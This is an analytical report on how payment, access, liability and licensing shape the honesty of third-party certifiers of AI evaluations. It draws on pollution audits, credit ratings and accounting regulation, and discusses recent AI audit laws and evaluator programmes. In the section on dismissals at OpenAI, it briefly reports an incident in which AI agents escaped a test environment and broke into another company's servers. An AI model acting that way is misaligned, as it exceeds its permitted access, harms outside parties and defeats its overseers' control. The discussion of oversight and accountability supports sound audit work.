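The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. The regulator requires the more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report the readings to the plant and the regulator.

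Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

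The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
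- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that in 29% of the audits there, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the colleges measured.

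Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as legal. Their readings were also 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. About six months after the last audits, the true emissions of plants in the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The largest cuts were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

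The 29% is a share of all readings, so auditors must have passed a larger share of the illegal ones. If half of the true readings were illegal, auditors passed 58% of those under the old system and about 12% under the new one. Someone who thought a plant equally likely to be over or under the limit should then have become only 63% confident after a reassuring reading from the old system, but 89% confident after one from the new system. (This assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.)

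Because the plants got all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor may still skip the measurements. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, so a central fund for AI certifiers can't be counted on to produce the same results without the other three changes.

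AI results are also harder to check than pollution. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but one that retests Harrow 2 may get a different score only because it wrote better prompts. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants for high pollution readings, whereas few authorities can yet punish AI developers in a comparable way.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Many credit rating agencies earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The gap between the ratings was larger when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in the agencies' methods alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But companies that bring an agency a lot of business may be unusual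 in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. A certifier could apply this finding cheaply by having staff who never deal with the developer make the final decision.

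In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies charged borrowers upfront. This stops a borrower from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower can still take its next bond to another agency.

### Who pays AI evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money. These terms remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company.

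METR takes donations instead of fees. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. METR also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But it still depends on the companies for access, and a company could harm METR much more by withdrawing that access than by withholding a fee.

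The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, has similar rules. Its co-founder Miles Brundage previously worked at OpenAI and led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, and that it accepts money from current and former AI company employees who aren't executives. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million and doesn't want to become an auditor. It plans only some pilot audits, so it has less need than a commercial certifier to please developers.

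AVERI limits the share of its funding that any one donor can provide, but this doesn't help when several donors want the same thing. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and has its own certification standard, so it stands to gain if more companies seek audits, and therefore if AVERI succeeds. It doesn't necessarily want lenient audits, though, because an insurer loses money when risky companies pass them.

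### Which outsiders get in

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. METR was working inside Anthropic at the time, with eleven weeks of access. Anthropic may have had good reasons to refuse, but by giving access to one evaluator and not the other, it chose who would evaluate it.

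In November, OpenAI chose four assessors for its first programme of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. The four are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four credible but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of being bought could influence an assessor more than any fee, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of its independence.

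Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before starting, so readers can judge them without knowing the results. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve the staff who work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

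Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be negotiating access for the second assessment at about the time it finishes its report on the first. Signing both agreements at the start would have removed some of the pressure to please OpenAI.

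OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good terms depends on employees willing to talk to it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers.

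OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR.

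The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked the IT staff to remove. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' behaviour possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

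Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak's duties certainly included talking to METR, but an employee can do that and still share something the rules forbid. OpenAI may also have reasons for keeping personnel matters private. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator.

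The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and about five weeks later it included METR in the new programme. It is harder to find out whether employees now speak less freely to METR. A certifier could reduce the problem by making a written agreement with the developer, before any interviews, on what staff may tell it. It could then give every employee a copy of the agreement.

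### Four remedies

Several reforms would take the choice of certifier or the payment away from the developer, but each leaves it some influence.

| Remedy | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Dependence on one developer's fees, and choice of a lenient certifier if the fund selects | Companies' joint influence over the fund, and control of access | A levy on developers and a new body to run it |
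| Random or regulator assignment | Choice of a lenient certifier | Control of access, and of scope unless the regulator sets it | Possible mismatches in expertise, and secrets shown to an outsider the developer didn't choose |
| Mandatory rotation | Long dependence on one client | Choice of the next certifier | Each newcomer has to learn the company's systems |
| Government evaluators | Commercial dependence | Political pressure, and refusal where testing is voluntary | Public money and scarce specialist staff |

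Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that companies pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that each leading company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. Ten million dollars would pay for 16 AAL-1 audits at Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate of the cost, so money needn't be the main obstacle.

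Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund. The plan's weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. A legal levy would prevent this. The fund also couldn't make a developer open its records, although the plan would give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and would sanction companies that retaliate.

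Random assignment addresses the problem of lenient certifiers more directly, but only if the developer can't reject many names. Suppose one of five qualified certifiers is lenient. Northfield would choose that one if it could, whereas a random draw would pick it 20% of the time. If Northfield could first reject three of the others by citing confidentiality, the chance would rise to 50%. A regulator should therefore rule on such objections itself. It might also have to draw from a short list, because few organisations understand both pathogens and AI models.

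Gujarat's experience is a reason to doubt that rotation alone would do much. The old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still reported falsely on a large scale, because the plant chose the next firm. The United States considered mandatory rotation for company auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s but didn't adopt it, even though three former heads of its securities regulator testified in favour. Rotation could be especially expensive in AI, where a certifier may need weeks to learn how a company trains and tests its models.

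Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but that independence helps little where testing is voluntary, as Anthropic's refusal in September shows. They also have trouble keeping specialists whom AI companies can pay much more. A specialist who hopes to join a company may go easy on it, whoever pays their current salary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and governments could impose their own.

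Insurers, investors or large customers could also hire the certifier, just as investors sometimes pay for ratings. Kahn reports that insurers might require audits before covering AI companies. An insurer would want the certificate to be accurate about the risks it covers, but would have less reason to care about its accuracy on a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover.

A government could add the repeat checks used in Gujarat to any of these remedies, though at a higher rate. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once. At the same rate, a certifier that signed one biased statement a year would have an 80% chance of escaping a check that year, so a second certifier should re-mark at least some of the transcripts behind every statement. The checks would also be a stronger deterrent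 if a certifier caught cheating could lose its licence.

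## Liability and professional regulation: what a false statement costs

AI certifiers don't yet need a licence, so Calder couldn't lose one for signing a false statement about Harrow 2. It could still lose clients or be held liable in court, but only if somebody discovered the statement was false.

### When a false statement pays

A certifier gains by signing a false statement when

B > p × (D + S + F)

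Here B is the benefit of signing and p is the chance that somebody exposes the falsehood. D stands for damages and legal costs, S for sanctions, and F for the profit the certifier would lose on future work.

Suppose Northfield will give Calder more work, worth $400,000 in profit, if Calder signs a clean statement it knows to be false. Exposure would cost Calder $4 million: $1 million in damages, a $500,000 fine and $2.5 million in lost profit. Signing is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%. If Northfield published the tasks and transcripts, anyone could mark the answers again, and the chance might be 30%. The expected cost would then be $1.2 million, three times the gain. If the tasks and transcripts stay secret, exposure may require a leak, a whistleblower or a disaster. At a 4% chance, the expected cost is $160,000, less than the $400,000 Calder gains by signing.

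Larger penalties can't always make up for secrecy. At a 4% chance of exposure, Calder would have to stand to lose more than $10 million to be deterred, and it may own only half of that. Random checks would work better. If a second certifier rechecked one in ten of Calder's engagements and always noticed a false statement, the chance of exposure would rise to 13.6% and the expected cost of a false statement to $544,000.

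The condition is optimistic in two ways. It ignores delay, although at a 10% discount rate a $4 million loss ten years away is worth only about $1.5 million today. It also assumes that clients avoid a certifier that has signed a false statement, when a developer looking for leniency might prefer such a certifier.

Carelessness is even harder to deter than lying. Suppose Calder could save $150,000 by skipping checks, which would raise its chance of approving a false claim from 2% to 10%. With a 4% chance of exposure, the extra expected cost is 8% × 4% × $4 million, or $12,800. With a 30% chance, it would be $96,000, still less than the saving. Inspectors who read Calder's files can penalise skipped checks whether or not the claim is false. If they read one file in five and each discovery cost Calder $1 million, skipping checks would have an expected cost of $200,000, more than the saving.

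### Who can sue an auditor

The client can sue for breach of contract, but a client that wanted a false statement has little reason to. Courts have been much less willing to let other readers sue.

In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender, Ultramares, could not sue an accounting firm for negligence over a balance sheet the firm had certified. Ultramares had relied on the certificate to lend money to a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. The firm had supplied 32 certified copies, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did allow a claim for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing in them.

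Many American states have since adopted a broader rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably relied on it. Those people must belong to a limited group that the professional meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide, in a particular kind of transaction.

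English courts look closely at why an auditor made a statement. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company relied on a manufacturer's audited accounts when it bought shares in the manufacturer and then took it over. The buyer alleged that the accounts showed a profit when the manufacturer had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty of care, because the purpose of a statutory audit was to help existing shareholders, as a body, supervise the managers, not to help investors pick shares.

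Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher. If a company's registration statement for a share sale contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the accountant who certified that part, usually without proving that they relied on the falsehood. To avoid liability, the accountant must prove that it investigated reasonably and believed what it certified. The section also covers other professionals who agree to be named as certifying part of the statement. If Northfield sold shares and included Calder's opinion in its registration statement, and Calder agreed to this, Calder might owe investors far more than it had earned.

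Suppose instead that a hospital paid for Harrow 2 because of Calder's statement, and lost money when a regulator withdrew the model. The hospital's claim would probably fail under *Ultramares* unless it could prove fraud or a close connection with Calder. The claim would have a better chance under section 552, because the specimen statement addresses buyers. A statement addressed to "the public" is more useful to readers than one addressed to Northfield, but a cautious lawyer would advise Calder not to make one.

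None of these rules helps somebody injured by a weapon that Harrow 2 helped to build. Section 552 covers financial loss, and the victim probably never read the statement. Courts have sometimes allowed claims for physical injury against a certifier. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. But she had relied on the seal, and her injury did not involve a third party's crime.

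### Licences, working papers and inspections

Regulators can punish poor work even if nobody sues. American states license accountants and can revoke their licences. Independence rules bar auditors from owning shares in their clients or selling them many kinds of consulting. The partner who leads a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, and the auditor must keep its working papers for seven. Firms also review one another's work outside listed-company audits, but only every three years.

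For listed companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors choose audits mostly by risk, read the files, and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which it didn't:

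| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found faults in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier. Of the brokerage-firm audits inspected in 2025, 66% had faults, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

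A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte. The deficiency rates may also be higher than for audits in general, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits. Still, the public can learn something from them about work done in private. An inspector with a security clearance could similarly read Calder's files, including hazardous transcripts, and publish how often Calder signed without enough evidence.

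But readers would then have to trust the inspector. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest results. The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, whereas the earlier trend implied 14% to 17%. Kramer puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft report in private, so outsiders can't see whether the board removed any findings.

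EY credits the one-year fall to 8% to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate was 12% in 2020, so 8% is less surprising than the one-year fall suggests. The 1 in 14,000 calculation rules out luck in the sampling, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Kramer admits the case for interference is speculative and suggests that companies ask their auditors how the draft and final reports differed.

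The PCAOB has also loosened its rules for how firms check their own quality. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate those checks (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it adopted an eased version of the standard, QC 1000 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

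### Arthur Andersen and EY

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, received a very light penalty and later a fatal one. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had overstated its profits for years. In 2000, Andersen earned $52 million from another client, Enron, about half of it for consulting.

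Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. By the end of August, Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

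Arthur Andersen's clients had begun leaving before its conviction in the Enron case, so lost business caused much of the damage. The firm's collapse also hurt thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron, and left the largest companies with four auditors to choose from. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement that let the firm survive. AI has even fewer qualified certifiers, so they would know that a regulator might hesitate to close one.

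EY was punished more slowly for its audits of the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. EY had audited Wirecard since 2009 and given it unqualified opinions, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had for years confirmed a large cash balance using documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking the bank directly. A certifier of AI evaluations takes a similar risk if it accepts the developer's own copies of the transcripts.

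In 2023, almost three years after Wirecard collapsed, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain others. The ban probably cost EY more than the fine.

Wirecard investors have fared badly in court. An American court dismissed claims against EY's German firm in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and the investors later dropped their appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors End Appeal Against German Ernst & Young Unit*. The law firm Heuking (2025) writes that several thousand investors had joined a test case in Germany, partly because EY could afford to pay. Deloitte Legal reports that shareholders were also claiming about €8.5 billion from Wirecard, whose estate had only about €650 million, and that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that their claims should not be treated like those of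 ordinary creditors.

In 2025 a Bavarian court removed EY from the Wirecard test case on the grounds that EY had not informed the market directly, since it gave its opinions to Wirecard, which then published them, according to Deminor's *Bavarian Court Excludes EY from Wirecard Model Proceedings, Citing Jurisdictional Limits*. The ruling concerns one German procedure and does not clear EY. But it suggests that a certifier's liability may depend on whether it publishes its statement itself or gives it to the developer to publish.

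Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who ultimately wants €1.5 billion, has had more success. On 11 December 2025, more than five years after the collapse, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must open their files to the company they audited, as the law firm SZA explains. The ruling doesn't give investors or the public the right to see them, and it would help nobody if an AI certifier had read everything at the developer's offices and kept no copies.

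### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies had great influence over investors and faced little liability. Regulators let banks and funds treat highly rated securities as safe, so a triple-A rating was valuable even to buyers who doubted it. A US Senate investigation later found that the agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the triple-A securities backed by subprime mortgages from 2006 and 2007.

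Credit rating agencies described their ratings as opinions about the future and claimed First Amendment protection. An SEC rule also exempted them from liability under section 11 of the Securities Act when a company included their ratings in its registration statement. Congress removed this exemption in 2010. The agencies then refused to let companies include their ratings, and sales of asset-backed securities stalled because their registration statements had to contain a rating. The SEC promptly let companies leave the ratings out.

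S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle government claims over ratings from before the financial crisis. By then, investors had lost their money and many of the people responsible had probably moved on.

AI certifiers could end up in the same position if a law attached benefits to their certificates without holding the certifiers responsible. For example, the 2025 draft of California's SB 813 gave developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified their system, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If a certificate could save Northfield from a $50 million judgement, Northfield would have a much stronger reason to press for a clean one.

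### Whether liability or inspection improves audits

Researchers can't randomly assign auditors to legal systems, so they compare places or periods with different rules. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared audits of American companies before they listed their shares, when section 11 applied, with audits of the same companies afterwards, when it was harder to sue the auditor. The accounts were more cautious under section 11, and the audits cost more. But companies also change when they go public, so liability may not be the only cause.

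Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) compared American states and found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might fail if the client came from a state where outsiders could more easily sue the auditor. However, the additional warnings are useful only if they are accurate.

The evidence is stronger for inspections. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with those in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after the PCAOB began inspecting a company's auditor, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible.

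More liability can also make opinions worse. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' legal exposure, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An AI certifier whose only fear was being sued over a clean statement might likewise add caveats to every conclusion, leaving readers unable to tell a serious problem from a trivial one.

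### AI certifiers in December 2026

The law on AI evaluators' liability is "almost entirely unresolved", according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, reports that evaluators face open-ended liability and that insurers have little basis for pricing it. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, wants insurance designed for the profession instead of general professional cover. Such policies usually pay for honest mistakes but not for fraud.

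Contracts currently determine much of what a certifier owes a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate access case by case, on terms the public rarely sees. A certifier can cap what it owes the developer, for example at the size of its fee, and use a disclaimer to limit what it owes everyone else. British auditors routinely write that they accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body, a practice that spread after a Scottish court let a bank's claim against an auditor proceed in 2002. If Calder wrote that nobody may rely on its statement, it would be safer from lawsuits, but the statement would be of little use to the public.

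Recent laws mostly put duties and penalties on developers:

| Rule | Outside assessment | Whom it can penalise |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers describe how they use outsiders, but need no audit | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Qualified outsiders evaluate models, with exceptions | Developer, under the EU's AI Act |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit, starting in 2028 | Developer |
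| California's AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 | Auditor |
| California's SB 813 | Voluntary state designation for verifiers | Verifier |

New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois', according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the current law does not include it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only Illinois requires yearly audits.

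The Illinois law covers developers of the most capable models with yearly revenue over $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of such models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains each deviation. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

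A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of the revenue of a company the law covers. The auditor faces no comparable penalty for a false report. The audit also checks a developer against its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could receive a clean report.

### California's registry and designated verifiers

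On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, feared a separate Californian system, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Under the first law, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't audit systems they helped to build or have interests that would impair their independence. Their staff can't negotiate for a job with the developer during an audit. Staff also can't audit work for which they had material responsibility as the developer's employees in the past year. The final law omits an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining the developer for 12 months after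 an audit.

Auditors must sign and date a report that describes its limits, including any material gaps in their access, and must keep the evidence for ten years. If an auditor violates these rules, the state can remove them from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general after giving them a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards are exempt from several of these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

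The law has two weaknesses as a check on attestations of unpublished results. First, it covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A voluntary statement that Harrow 2 solved 76 of 200 tasks probably falls outside that scope, so Calder might never have to register. Second, the law lets the state receive complaints but doesn't provide for routine inspections, and outsiders who can't see the transcripts will rarely know they have grounds to complain. Calder's own staff might know, and the law forbids an auditor to retaliate against employees who report the auditor.

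The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The state must write the criteria for designation by 2028. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as material misrepresentation in an audit report, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. These organisations may charge market rates but can't let payment depend on the result.

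Lawmakers removed the protection for developers in stages. A later draft replaced the original defence with a presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Amendments in August also removed a planned safety commission and the state's duty to develop minimum standards, which the industry group BSA welcomed. Developers do not have to hire a designated verifier, so losing the designation will do a verifier little harm unless customers or insurers ask for it.

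Brundage and colleagues want a body more like the PCAOB. This nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would need government approval for its standards and could revoke a certifier's accreditation. It could also inspect files that the public can't see, and neither Californian law guarantees such inspections. The changes at the PCAOB are a reason to give the new body secure funding and to let it publish its inspectors' original findings alongside the final ones.

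### Capped liability and safe harbours

Strict liability could drive out the small nonprofits that currently do much of the best work. Suppose 3% of an honest certifier's clean statements are false, a false one has a 4% chance of being discovered, and the resulting claim is for $1 billion. The expected liability is then $1.2 million per clean statement, at least twice Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a basic audit. METR takes no fees that could cover this.

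Losing small firms isn't always harmful. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies after the United States tightened regulation in 2002, and that they tended to do worse work than those that stayed. In AI, however, some of the experts are small organisations, and a large accounting firm with plenty of insurance may not know how to elicit a model's abilities.

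A cap would make honest mistakes affordable. In the example, a $5 million cap would reduce Calder's expected liability to $6,000 per statement. But it would not deter a lie worth $400,000, because a 4% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of only $200,000. The cap should therefore cover honest mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. When EY audited Wirecard, German law capped damages for a negligent audit of a listed company at €4 million but set no cap for an intentional breach. After the scandal, Germany raised the cap for these audits to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

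A safe harbour would protect a certifier that followed an agreed standard, even if its conclusion was wrong. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours, provided auditors comply with established best practices. Certifiers may then do only what the standard lists, which is a particular danger while AI has few settled standards. A certifier should lose the protection if it ignored evidence it knew about, overstated its access or destroyed its files.

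The rules can also discourage defensive wording. If the safe harbour required a certifier to state the exact claim, the checks it made and the evidence it lacked, Calder could not protect itself by being vague. It might still choose a narrow claim, but that would often be an improvement. "The model solved 76 of 200 tasks" is easier to defend in court than "the model is safe", and Calder has better evidence for it.
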